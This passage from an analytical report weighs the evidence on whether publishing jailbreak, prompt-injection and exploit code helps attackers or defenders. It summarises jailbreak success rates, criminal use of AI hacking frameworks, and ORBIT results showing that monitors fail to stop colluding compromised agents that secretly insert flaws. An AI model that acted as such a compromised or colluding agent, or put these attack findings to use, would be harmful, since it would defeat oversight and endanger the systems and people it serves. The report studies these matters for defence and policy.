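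The six Skills had a mean success rate of 72.65%, close to the 72.86% published for the original attacks. As with Jailbreak Foundry, individual results differed much more than the averages. One attack scored 37.5 points above its published rate and another scored 34 points below.

Wu and colleagues then ran 30 Skills against three newer models. The success rate was 90.56% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31.25% on GPT-5.5 and 11.44% on Claude Opus 4.8. If the package and running cost were the same for each model, a success against the Claude model would cost about eight times as much as one against the DeepSeek model. An attacker who only wants a harmful answer can choose the most vulnerable model, but one who wants to manipulate a particular company's assistant has to attack whichever model the company uses.

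In another test, they varied how much of a paper the system could read. Skills made from excerpts of a paper's beginning, middle and end succeeded against GPT-4o 60.56% of the time, compared with 32.22% for Skills made from a single background paragraph. The second figure is hard to interpret because they did no run without a Skill, and the agent that wrote the attacks may have supplied much of the technique itself. But the first figure is nearly twice as high, so the details in a paper do seem to help whoever builds from it.

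Like Fang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues warn that their system may end up "lowering the barrier to misuse" by making attacks easier to run in batches.

These success rates come from automated judges, which can count answers an attacker couldn't use. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how often this happened with two older models. Five copies of a very small model sent 225 attacks to each target. The automated judge counted 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes. One of the researchers then read every supposed success and found actionable harmful content in 45.8% of all the attacks on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude. Claude's apparent successes were mostly refusals in the requested format or harmless reinterpretations of the request.

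For an attacker who needs instructions that work, p against Claude Sonnet 4 was therefore close to zero, and free code would not have changed that. The exact figure is uncertain because one person made all the judgments and did not record them individually. Using a more lenient published standard that also counts partial compliance, three automated graders put the harmful share for Claude at between 1.9% and 11.6%, well below their figures for GPT-4o.

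### Nine flaws with the hand-built parts, none without

Jailbreaks are short pieces of text, and the software around them is simple. Finding flaws in a program takes more tooling, and Riegler and colleagues ran a second experiment that separates the effect of the tooling from that of the model.

They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine security flaws in it, each of a different type. They also added harmless code that looks dangerous, to trigger false alarms in simple keyword searches. Then they gave the program to the same small model, which has 1.2 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop.

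In the full version, the model was one part of a pipeline. Pattern-matching rules searched the source code for suspicious constructions. Another part fed the program malformed inputs, starting from examples the researchers had written by hand, while a standard tool checked for memory errors. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

In the stripped-down version, the researchers removed the hand-written inputs, the pattern-matching rules and a step that corrected the model's labels. The model had to write its own inputs, and none triggered any of the nine flaws. Some contained placeholder text or commands that broke off halfway. On a looser test, which only required pointing to the right line of source code, the model found two of the nine flaws and correctly named the type of only one.

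The software around a model, called a harness, can supply most of an attack's capability. In the full pipeline, conventional techniques found seven of the nine flaws using the prepared inputs and rules, and an ordinary search had already found the one flaw credited to the model. An attacker with the model but not the hand-built parts would have had almost nothing. Riegler and colleagues cite similar evidence for much larger models. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, the same model completed from 20% to 80%, depending on which publicly ranked harness it ran in. Releasing a harness that makes this much difference can matter more than releasing any single payload.

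The other lesson, which limits the first, is that the pipeline was closely fitted to the program it was tested on. Riegler and colleagues developed it through five versions, always testing it on the same nine flaws. An early version scored a false 100% because it read the answers from comments in the source code, a mistake the researchers corrected. To catch the last flaw, an integer overflow, they added a search for the particular kind of arithmetic that causes it. Nobody should expect the final pipeline to score nine out of nine on another program. An attacker who downloaded it would still have to adapt it, and the experiment doesn't show how much time or money that would take.

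Riegler and colleagues reply that tuning the pipeline cannot explain why the model failed on its own. That is true, and it supports their main argument that evaluators shouldn't credit a model with what its harness does, but it doesn't show how much the harness would help elsewhere. They also tested only one size of model, and a stronger one might have found the flaws without the hand-built parts. As models improve, this kind of code could lose much of its value to attackers, or it could improve along with them.

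Their case for releasing the pipeline is in some tension with their findings. They write that anyone who can read the paper and run a small model could already attain these capabilities. But elsewhere they attribute the nine out of nine to months of design work and skills that are not widely available, and they say that "scaffolds become commodity once published". If the work took experts months, F was high for everyone else, and publication lowers it sharply.

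### Which attackers are short of code

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-step scale of attackers that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Casual users are near the bottom of such a scale, organised criminals around the middle and states at the top.

**Casual users** make few attempts and have little skill, the two conditions that make packaging valuable. But many of them only want a chatbot to answer a forbidden question, and copying a free handwritten jailbreak from a forum is easier than installing a research framework and paying for access to a model. The people who gain most can run code but can't write it. Security professionals call them script kiddies, and Carlini and colleagues describe them as reusing exploits against software with known flaws. Without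 a packaged exploit or prompt injection, they might not attack at all.

**Organised criminals** can usually write code or pay for it, and they spread the cost over many victims, but they still avoid the expense when they can. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that the large fixed cost of developing an exploit makes attackers slow to adopt new ones. Their model also predicts that mass attackers will use only one flaw per program version and prefer flaws that are easy to exploit. Allodi and colleagues found that data on mass attacks supported all three predictions.

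*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) suggests that such attackers need few exploits. Exploit kits, which are ready-made attack packages sold on black markets, drove millions of attacks with no more than ten exploits per kit, and more recent kits contained three or four. Attackers kept using the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale.

This evidence suggests that a criminal group with an exploit that still works has little use for another, so most additions to a public library will not interest it. But if groups put off adopting new exploits because they are expensive, free code for a new and widespread flaw removes that reason to wait. If so, the releases that help organised crime most are the few that are both recent and easy to use against many victims. Researchers can test this against records of attacks that followed past releases.

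**States** are the least likely to need anyone else's code. Carlini and colleagues think states already have all the resources they could need, and Riegler and colleagues say much the same about state-aligned groups. States may still use free help, though. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on records of how established hacking groups from more than 20 countries, some of them state-sponsored, had tried to use Google's Gemini. Their requests included help with scripts and research into publicly reported vulnerabilities. Well-funded attackers evidently save time when they can, but a few saved hours are unlikely to decide whether a state carries out an operation.

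Developers often object that the attackers who matter could build the code themselves. This is mostly true of states and partly true of criminal groups. The usual reply is that there are far more unskilled attackers, so releasing the code can do a lot of harm even if it helps each of them only a little.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on more than the number of people. Murray and colleagues estimate the harm from a type of attack by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 skilled groups each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 20% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success. Another 10,000 novices each make 5 attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $5,000 of damage per success. The groups cause $1 billion of damage a year and the novices $2.5 million. Packaged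 code that made the novices ten times as successful would add $22.5 million, less than the $30 million added by raising the groups' success rate from 20% to 20.6%.

The result reverses if a novice's success can do serious damage. At $500,000 per success, the same tenfold improvement would add $2.25 billion. So the main question is whether the code lets unskilled people reach valuable targets or only succeed more often against low-value ones. Murray and colleagues call the first effect target uplift and the second efficacy uplift. They call an increase in the number of attacks volume uplift.

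Their results don't settle the matter, partly because they are estimates of the effect of AI assistance, not of released code. Across nine scenarios, they found that AI didn't consistently help less skilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. They also asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about the chance of success, and the reply about numerous novices depends on one of those quantities, the number of attackers.

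Novices have done little damage partly because they often don't know what to do with a system once they are inside it. They can't learn this from attack libraries, but they increasingly can from language models. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from employees of the energy company Enron for passwords. The models found about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool and raised fewer false alarms, but they cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool. As this kind of help gets cheaper, an exploit becomes more valuable to people who couldn't have profited from it before.

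New attackers would have plenty of victims. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that vulnerable organisations are plentiful, and that a shortage of skilled people and the work of developing exploits limit the number of attacks today. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They also cite a 2017 finding that turning a known vulnerability into an exploit takes about three weeks on average, and a packaged exploit removes that kind of work. But they note that fear of arrest also restrains attackers. Ready-made code does not reduce that fear, so a release will create fewer new attackers than there are people able to run the code.

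## Did attacks rise when exploit code was published?

Ready-made code can make attacks easier without making them more common, because the people who use it might have attacked anyway and people who otherwise wouldn't attack might never download it. To find out whether attacks increase, researchers have to look at what happened after real releases. Most of the data concern exploits for ordinary software. There is less data on prompt injection and AI hacking tools, though some of it shows more directly what attackers did.

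### Exploits released before the patch

*Prioritization to Prediction*, Volume 6 (2020), a report by the research firm Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, covered 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. It compared how fast several hundred organisations fixed the flaws with how attempts to exploit them spread, from the first organisation to detect an attempt to the last. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation came 47 days earlier on average, and attackers had the advantage for about 12 of the 15 months covered. When the patch came first, defenders had the advantage for about 8 months.

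A Cyentia blog post on these results gave two possible explanations. Early exploit code might help attackers start sooner, or it might help defenders write detection signatures (the patterns security products use to recognise attacks) and so notice attacks that were already happening. The post's author admitted he was biased towards the first explanation, as he had publicly insulted researchers in 2010 for releasing exploits carelessly. He still thought you couldn't tell from the data which explanation was right.

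Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) studied flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using data from nearly 500 organisations. Exploitation started 98 days earlier on average when exploit code preceded the patch. Signatures for those flaws arrived later, which counts against the idea that early code merely reveals hidden attacks. Organisations also took longer to fix flaws with early exploits, averaging 63 days compared with 53 for the others.

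The report also found that exploited flaws with public code saw nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as exploited flaws without it, across six times as many organisations. The research leaves quite a lot of doubt, especially about the factor of 15, although Kenna's chief technology officer said that it "should remove any doubt", according to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*.

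The main problem is that the factor of 15 compares different flaws, not the same flaw with and without published code, and some flaws are more attractive than others. A flaw that lets a stranger run commands on a widely used server will draw both exploit writers and criminals, and it would draw the criminals even if nobody published any code. Help Net Security reports that published exploits of this kind, which allow remote code execution, see 30 times as much use, so the type of flaw evidently matters a great deal.

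Attacks can also lead to the publication of exploit code. Rapid7, Metasploit's owner, says that its researchers study exploits found in criminals' malware kits and write safe versions of them, and that users send in recordings of recent attacks. Better detection could also inflate the factor of 15 if flaws with public code are more likely to have a signature. The finding about late signatures doesn't rule this out, because it concerns when code was published, not whether it was.

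The 10-day difference in repair time may also have little to do with the code. Organisations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of their Linux and SAP flaws. If early exploits were slightly more common for software that is hard to patch, that alone could produce a 10-day gap. The data do suggest that early code did not make organisations patch faster, contrary to its supporters' hopes.

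Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, 3.7% showed signs of exploitation, and 1.3% had both. So about 20% of the flaws with public code showed signs of exploitation, compared with 2.6% of those without.

Help Net Security also reports that about two-thirds of observed exploitations had no known public code. The base rates give the same two-thirds as a share of exploited flaws, not of attack activity, so the figure does little to show that publishing exploits is safe. If flaws with public code saw 15 times as much activity on average as those without, they accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the activity.

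Kenna supplied much of the data and sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it stood to gain from a finding that public exploit code is a sign of danger. That doesn't make the finding wrong. Public code can be an excellent warning sign even if it causes few of the attacks. A customer can use that sign to decide what to patch without knowing whether the code causes attacks, but someone deciding whether to publish the code needs to know.

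### Metasploit and the honeypots

A much older study, *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (2007), looked at packaging itself. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier searched almost four years of records from honeypots (decoy machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact) at about 50 sites in 30 countries. They wanted to know how much of the hostile traffic came from script kiddies, and they used Metasploit as a proxy because almost anyone could run it.

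Ramirez-Silva and Dacier first ran Metasploit's exploits against one of their own decoys and recorded the traffic. They then searched a database of past traffic, sorted into about 150,000 groups with similar patterns, and found around 19,000 groups that matched their recordings. Many of these had probably come from other tools that happened to probe the same services. To remove them, they kept only the 700 groups whose busiest day fell within five days of the date the matching exploit was added to Metasploit.

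Activity in these groups peaked one day after release and was largely over a day later. This surprised the researchers, who had expected script kiddies to hear about a new exploit gradually, so that attacks would tail off over days or weeks. They concluded that the exploits' users were organised people who watched for new releases and probably had networks of hijacked computers ready to try them. They wrote that people who publish Metasploit exploits should know that they are helping such groups.

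The researchers acknowledged that the numbers were small. Two looser searches brought the total to about 2,080 groups, which is 1.4% of the kinds of traffic in the database, not of all attacks. But each honeypot site monitored only three internet addresses, so the attacks it recorded were probably parts of much larger scans.

The peak near the release date is partly a product of the method, since the researchers filtered out any group that peaked at another time. This would also have removed script kiddies who took a month to get going, so the study can't show that they were absent. But the filter doesn't explain why the bursts were so short or why so many groups peaked near the release date. If their busiest days had fallen at random over four years, about 140 of the 19,000 groups would have peaked within the 11-day window, but the researchers found 700.

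Ramirez-Silva and Dacier thought that a new version of Metasploit might revive interest in the exploits it already contained, so in one of their looser searches they looked for peaks around each later version as well. They found about 1,300 more groups. But the search added seven windows in which peaks could fall by chance, and by the same rough calculation, chance alone could have produced up to 970 groups. The two largest bursts also came one and two days before a new version, and each involved a single exploit. This is weak evidence that rereleasing an old exploit leads to attacks.

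Early bursts of attacks also appeared before some exploits were first added to Metasploit, so some attackers already had a working version. This fits Rapid7's defence of the tool in *Security Death Match*, a blog post arguing for free exploit collections over paid ones. The company says that defenders are usually a month to a year behind criminals and take ideas from them, and that criminals can easily afford paid collections. It also says that free publication destroys the value of exploits that would otherwise sell for an estimated $20,000 to $250,000 on the black market.

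That last argument also counts against publication, because a free exploit is available to criminals who couldn't have paid $20,000. Rapid7's better argument is that publication has pushed software companies into releasing patches for flaws they had known about for months. Rapid7 gives no figures, but the Cyentia results don't contradict this, because Cyentia measured how fast customers installed patches, not how fast vendors wrote them. If both are right, publication gets patches written sooner but leaves customers exposed until they install them.

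### What players did with attacks that had beaten them

None of these studies can follow attack code from one person to the next, but the online game Tensor Trust makes this possible for prompt injection. Each player protects a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model, and other players submit text meant to make the model grant them access. Players can read the full text of every attack on their own account and see whether it worked, so that they can repair their defences.

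Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. They matched each attack text a player received with up to five others that were circulating among similar players at the same time but never reached that player. They then checked which of these texts the player used against someone else within a week.

| What the text had done | Reused within a week |
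|---|---|
| Beat the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Made the model reveal the access code | 7.4% |
| Came close, but failed under the game's rules | 1.0% |
| Failed | 0.72% |
| Never reached the player | 0.03% |

The last row is low because players mostly had no way to read attacks on other people. Comparing successes with failures is more informative, because players could read both. They overwhelmingly copied what had worked, so in this setting, knowing that a payload works was a large part of its value.

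Most players who copied attacks were already attackers. A successful attack was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to be copied than a failed one among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, compared with 17.4 points among those who had made at least 50 attacks. Being beaten made almost no difference to whether a player later attacked anyone. Of 3,244 players who attacked others, only 6 made their first attack with a text they had received.

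There was little sign of new attackers, but existing ones had better material. Of the attacks Chen and colleagues traced, 8.9% used texts that the player had already received, as did 23.2% of the successful ones. These texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that players were the first to use. Hiding the texts would have prevented fewer than 23.2% of the successes, because the same players would have tried other attacks and some of those would have worked.

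The benefit to defenders was partial. After 73% of breaches, the account's owner didn't return within a week. Owners who did return changed their defence 78% of the time, and 45% of the time they used the attack, or a close variant, on someone else. The exact text that had broken in succeeded 86% of the time before the change and 36% afterwards. The success rate of close variants also fell, by 24.5 points more than it did against other players over the same period. That estimate is based on 203 breaches, and five families of attack account for 45% of its weight.

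The game rewarded players for attacking, the money was virtual, and the models date from 2023. A real company has no reason to turn an attack on its rivals, and a real attacker risks arrest. The finding most likely to hold outside the game is that active attackers quickly copy attack texts that have already worked. Of the copying within two weeks, 81% happened on the first day.

### From forum talk to confirmed intrusions

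Since 2025, developers have released several AI hacking frameworks that connect a language model to existing security tools and let it decide which to use. Reports of criminal use followed quickly, but the evidence in the early reports was much weaker than their headlines implied.

HexStrike AI was the first to attract wide attention. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that within hours of the tool's release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws. According to The Hacker News (2025), some said they had already used it to break into Citrix systems, and they offered others a list of machines that looked vulnerable. Check Point wrote that attackers also claimed it cut the time to exploit such flaws from days to under 10 minutes.

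These claims all came from forum users with a reputation to build and possibly something to sell. SC Media noted that at least one of the Citrix flaws was a zero-day, so attackers could have known of it before a fix existed. A break-in through that flaw would not by itself show that HexStrike was used. Yet OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the tool's use resulted in "real-world security breaches". Attack counts based on such databases will include forum boasts.

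Better evidence came eight months later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese state-linked group that used HexStrike and another framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google's analysts, who observed this use themselves, describe the group searching for weaknesses and checking them, but don't report that it broke into either target.

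The evidence on a third framework, CyberStrikeAI, is circumstantial. Its developer put it on GitHub in November 2025, and Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* counted 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026. One belonged to a server that Amazon had linked to a criminal campaign against more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, and Team Cymru also saw traffic between that server and FortiGate devices. The campaign therefore probably used CyberStrikeAI, but this evidence doesn't show what the tool contributed. According to Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, the attackers got in through weak or reused passwords on login pages open to the internet. The other 20 addresses could belong to criminals, security testers or students.

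Criminals were using ARTEX in the same month that its developer released it on GitHub, August 2026, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI says ARTEX was used in attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also describes a compromise of a cloud backup service's customers that led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

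Amazon has independent evidence. Moses reports on the company's security blog that its decoy machines received requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The requests included the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns.

Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer of ARTEX denied responsibility, saying on 8 October that others had abused the tool, and later took it down. Copies, modified versions and a paid edition kept circulating after that, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

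Even ARTEX doesn't quite show whether attacks *rose*. The FBI lists attacks that used the tool, but not how many the same groups would have carried out without it. It says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations, but the users also include state-backed groups, which already had plenty of expertise. The alert came out during a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the aviation authority, and some people blamed ARTEX for them. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence of a connection.

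Attackers also have alternatives to ARTEX. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that ran for weeks on Claude Code, an ordinary commercial coding agent. Trend Micro found two groups whose AI agents wrote many of their hacking tools on the spot. Those tools were harder to detect than ready-made ones, although both groups also used well-known public tools. Happe and colleagues cite an attack on Thailand's finance ministry in which an open-source harness did the hacking autonomously. Without ARTEX, some of its users would probably have turned to one of these options, but it seems unlikely that all of them would have, or as quickly.

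### Do real attackers use academic attacks?

Most packaged attacks on AI models come from research papers, and researchers have long suspected that criminals ignore these attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, drew on three real-world case studies to argue that attackers get past machine-learning systems with much simpler tactics than many academic attacks use. Those academic attacks rely on gradients, which show how each small change to an input affects a model's output, to find the most damaging changes.

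That was before most people had used a chatbot, and before Zou and colleagues published their gradient-based suffix attack. Later reports still mostly describe simple methods. Google's analysts found that state-linked groups got round Gemini's safeguards by inventing a professional role for the model, which anyone could think to do. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that attackers use language models to speed up familiar work and rarely for novel attacks.

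These reports are incomplete because a company sees only the misuse it catches on its own service. An attacker who runs an optimised jailbreak against an open model on his own computer won't appear in anyone's misuse report. Cisco Talos has partly got round this by collecting prompt logs that attackers left on machines. It sorts the activity in those logs into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and hunting for vulnerabilities. In all three, attackers are using AI as a tool, which may require a jailbreak but not a sophisticated one.

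Attackers are much more interested in published material about software flaws than in published jailbreaks. Google's analysts saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test proof-of-concept exploits. Other attackers experimented with a public add-on for Claude that contains knowledge from more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports. Attackers seem to use public research when it helps them break into something valuable, and for now a published exploit does that more often than a published jailbreak.

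### What carries over to attacks that have long been public

The 98-day figure applies to code published before defenders have a patch. It doesn't apply to a library of old attacks, because attackers can't get a head start on flaws that have been public for years. Among the evidence on exploits, the search for revived Metasploit exploits is the closest match to a developer repackaging known attacks, and it found little beyond what chance would produce. This supports the developers' claim that packaging old attacks adds little, but only weakly, because it is one small study from 2007.

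But an old exploit can still be dangerous. If organisations need 900 days to fix half of their Linux and SAP flaws, a two-year-old exploit for such software still has many targets. Before packaging an old exploit, a developer should check how many machines remain vulnerable rather than rely on how long ago the flaw became public.

The comparison is harder for prompt injection, which has no patch. Old payloads lose their effect as models change, so the risk lies mainly in new payloads that work on current systems, even though every injection is arguably like an exploit released before a patch that never comes. The game suggests that active attackers would copy these new payloads within a day, and that defenders who saw them would fix only part of the problem. Attackers would probably copy far less from a collection of injections that mostly fail against current models, since players in the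 game hardly ever copied failed attacks.

ARTEX is the most worrying case for developers who rely on the argument that their attacks are already known. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* reports that the intrusions often came through access that organisations had already granted to suppliers and partners, so much of the damage didn't depend on a secret flaw. The release added software that could string the steps together quickly against many targets. An evaluation framework that only sends old jailbreaks to a model and scores the replies is very different from that software, but one that includes a capable hacking agent is much closer to it, even if every technique the agent uses has been public for a decade.

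## What do defenders gain from shared attack code?

Developers usually just assert that released attack code helps defenders more than it helps attackers, or argue it by analogy. Hagag and colleagues explain why ORBIT, their framework for testing groups of agents, should save defenders more work than it saves attackers.

### Whose work gets cheaper?

According to the ORBIT paper, every study of a defence previously had to build its own test environment before testing anything. The paper argues that this work burdens defence research more than attack research, because attacks carry over between systems more readily than defences do. Researchers studying attacks can therefore reuse earlier work more often, so a shared environment saves more work for those studying defences. With ORBIT, a researcher can test a new defence against all the existing attacks by editing a configuration file, whereas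 a new attack still requires programming.

The last step compares the wrong things, because a new defence requires programming too. Elsewhere in the paper, Hagag and colleagues write that adding either an attack or a defence "only requires implementing a short protocol". After that, a configuration file is enough to run a new attack against every defence, or a new defence against every attack. Sharing the code therefore seems to save about as much work for new defences as for new attacks.

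The claim that attacks transfer more readily than defences also complicates the case for release. If it is true, attacks developed in ORBIT are more likely to work on real systems than defences developed there. Hagag and colleagues also argue that ORBIT's attacks are hard to reuse against systems with a different architecture. Both claims can be true if attacks transfer badly and defences transfer even worse, but then a defence that does well in ORBIT may not protect many other systems.

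A better reason to expect defenders to gain more is that they have more to test. A criminal needs only one attack to work and can often try it on the real target. Someone proposing a defence has to show that it stops many attacks and still lets the agents do their ordinary work, which takes a controlled environment with both harmful and harmless tasks. ORBIT supplies the environment and the tasks, and running them is fairly cheap. The paper's experiments covered about 90 conditions and cost $7,974 in total.

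### What ORBIT's attacks revealed

The most useful of those experiments tested four defences on a coding task in which several agents fix different faults in the same program. In one version, an attacker controls a single agent, which tries to secretly add a security flaw, and in the other, two agents collude. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
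|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions in the agents' prompts | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action separately | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also remembers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |
| Second model that summarises untrusted text | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian each cut the compromised agent's success by 60 points, but neither had a measurable effect on collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for the monitor against collusion runs from 19% to 44%, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

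The defences also had drawbacks. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, though the agents recovered by trying again. Making the monitor less sensitive removed these false alarms but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%. The second model caused a 9.2-point drop in the share of faults the agents fixed, whether or not there was an attack.

A company choosing a defence can use all of these findings, which a study of one attack could not have provided. It can learn them from the paper without downloading any code. The code helps developers test whether a new defence stops collusion.

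ORBIT's attacks use fixed templates, which Hagag and colleagues say probably makes the defences look better than they are. An attacker who adapted to the monitor might succeed more than 12% of the time. A defence's failures are more reliable evidence than its successes, because if a fixed attack gets past it, a cleverer attacker should too. Defenders can therefore use a shared set of attacks to prove that a defence fails, but not that it works.

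### Thirteen broken defences, then twelve more

In 2017, almost no researchers working on image classifiers tested new defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get round a particular defence. By 2020 nearly all of them did, partly because other researchers kept publishing attacks that broke earlier defences. Yet Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences they tested that year using only tools already well known in the field.

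Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often took an attack that had beaten an earlier defence and ran it against their own without adapting it. The researchers suspected that this was partly because earlier papers usually presented the final attack without explaining how it was developed. Packaged attack code also leaves out that explanation. They therefore described their reasoning for each defence, including their initial guesses about its weaknesses. They formed many of those guesses by reading the defence's source code, which they could get in all thirteen cases, so open defence code was at least as important to this work as open attack code.

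The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally been published with attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to resist injections. Its developers had reported that the attacks packaged with AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, whereas an automated search that revised its attacks after each result succeeded 96% of the time.

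More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks "are often among the easiest to ..." with new attacks.

Later work finds the same gap, though not always such a large one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a small Qwen model, the defences that did best against fixed attacks still let adaptive ones succeed up to 50% of the time. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives another reason to distrust low attack success rates. The fixed attack it used succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would look almost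 perfect. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences can do well on one public benchmark and fail on others.

A fixed set of attacks still has some value as a test. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters that detect known attacks can block unsophisticated attackers, even though every filter they tested failed against a determined one. A company whose product resists every packaged attack is safer from people who only run packaged attacks. But some of those people could not attack without the packages, so part of this benefit only offsets a danger that packaging created.

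### Checking other people's results

Shared code also lets researchers check one another's work. When Chao and colleagues launched JailbreakBench in 2024, they said many jailbreak results were impossible to reproduce because the researchers had withheld their prompts or code, or had used commercial models that kept changing.

Chao and colleagues found that the suffix attack Zou and colleagues published in 2023 succeeded only 3% of the time against Llama 2, less than earlier work had reported. They believed the rate was lower because they had used harder requests and a stricter judge. Because they published the prompts and the models' replies, anyone can test this explanation by scoring the same replies with a different judge. Saved replies also remain available after a company changes or retires its model, which solves part of the third problem.

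Within two months of the collection's preliminary release, several groups, including the developers of Google's Gemini 1.5, were using its prompts, judge or list of harmful requests. This is better evidence of a benefit to defenders than most developers offer, but it doesn't show that any model became safer.

Withheld code still makes it hard to test current models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that almost no adaptive attack can be rerun on new models, because most researchers keep the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse. The only reproducible public attack they found succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against a Gemini model protected by Google's usual defences. Their own attack succeeded in 6 with a modest number of attempts.

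Defenders have many fixed attacks but few adaptive ones, though they can learn little about the strongest current models from fixed attacks and would learn more from adaptive ones. Publishing adaptive attacks would help both defenders and attackers more, because both can use an attack that adapts to a new model.

Even with the attack code, a test may be uninformative. *RAISED* (2026) tested its prompt-injection defence against a public adaptive attack, but the attack never succeeded often enough to learn which attempts were promising. The paper therefore claims only that its defence resists fixed attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

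### Training for the test

Publishing attacks can also make them less useful as a test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn that developers can raise a model's score without making it more robust, by training it on public prompts or tuning it to a public judge. They kept their own attack set private partly for this reason. Chao and colleagues had also worried about the judge, so they barred people from using their benchmark's judge to develop the attacks or defences they submit.

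Chao and colleagues count training on published jailbreaks as a benefit of release, but whether it helps depends on how far the training generalises. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences trained on known attacks, and all three failed against new ones. Training on a public attack probably stops that attack and close variants, which is useful, but the model's score on those attacks is then little evidence of how well it resists others.

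Maple and colleagues may have seen this effect in their own results. They measure robustness with a resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate without an attack − safe-response rate under attack

Across eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the safe-response rate fell by 7.57 points under attack, from 88.92% to 81.35%. Three of the models gave *fewer* unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Such a model would refuse even a harmless request in a familiar jailbreak format, and it might still answer a harmful one if the format were unfamiliar.

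This explanation is unproven. The models may also have been robust or failed to understand the altered requests, or the automated judge may have made mistakes. If the models recognized the techniques, keeping the prompts private was not enough to prevent it, because the techniques were already known and developers could have trained on other examples of them.

### When does publication favour defence?

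Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out conditions that determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another. Researchers often argue that somebody else would soon have published the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because any researcher could use it, and they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

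Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing code widens this zone to include less skilled attackers. It also helps less skilled defenders, who may be unable to build anything from a paper alone.

Defenders gain if they did not already know about the problem, if a good fix exists, and if the fix can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet the last two conditions, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast these with a flaw in master-key locks. A 2003 paper showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

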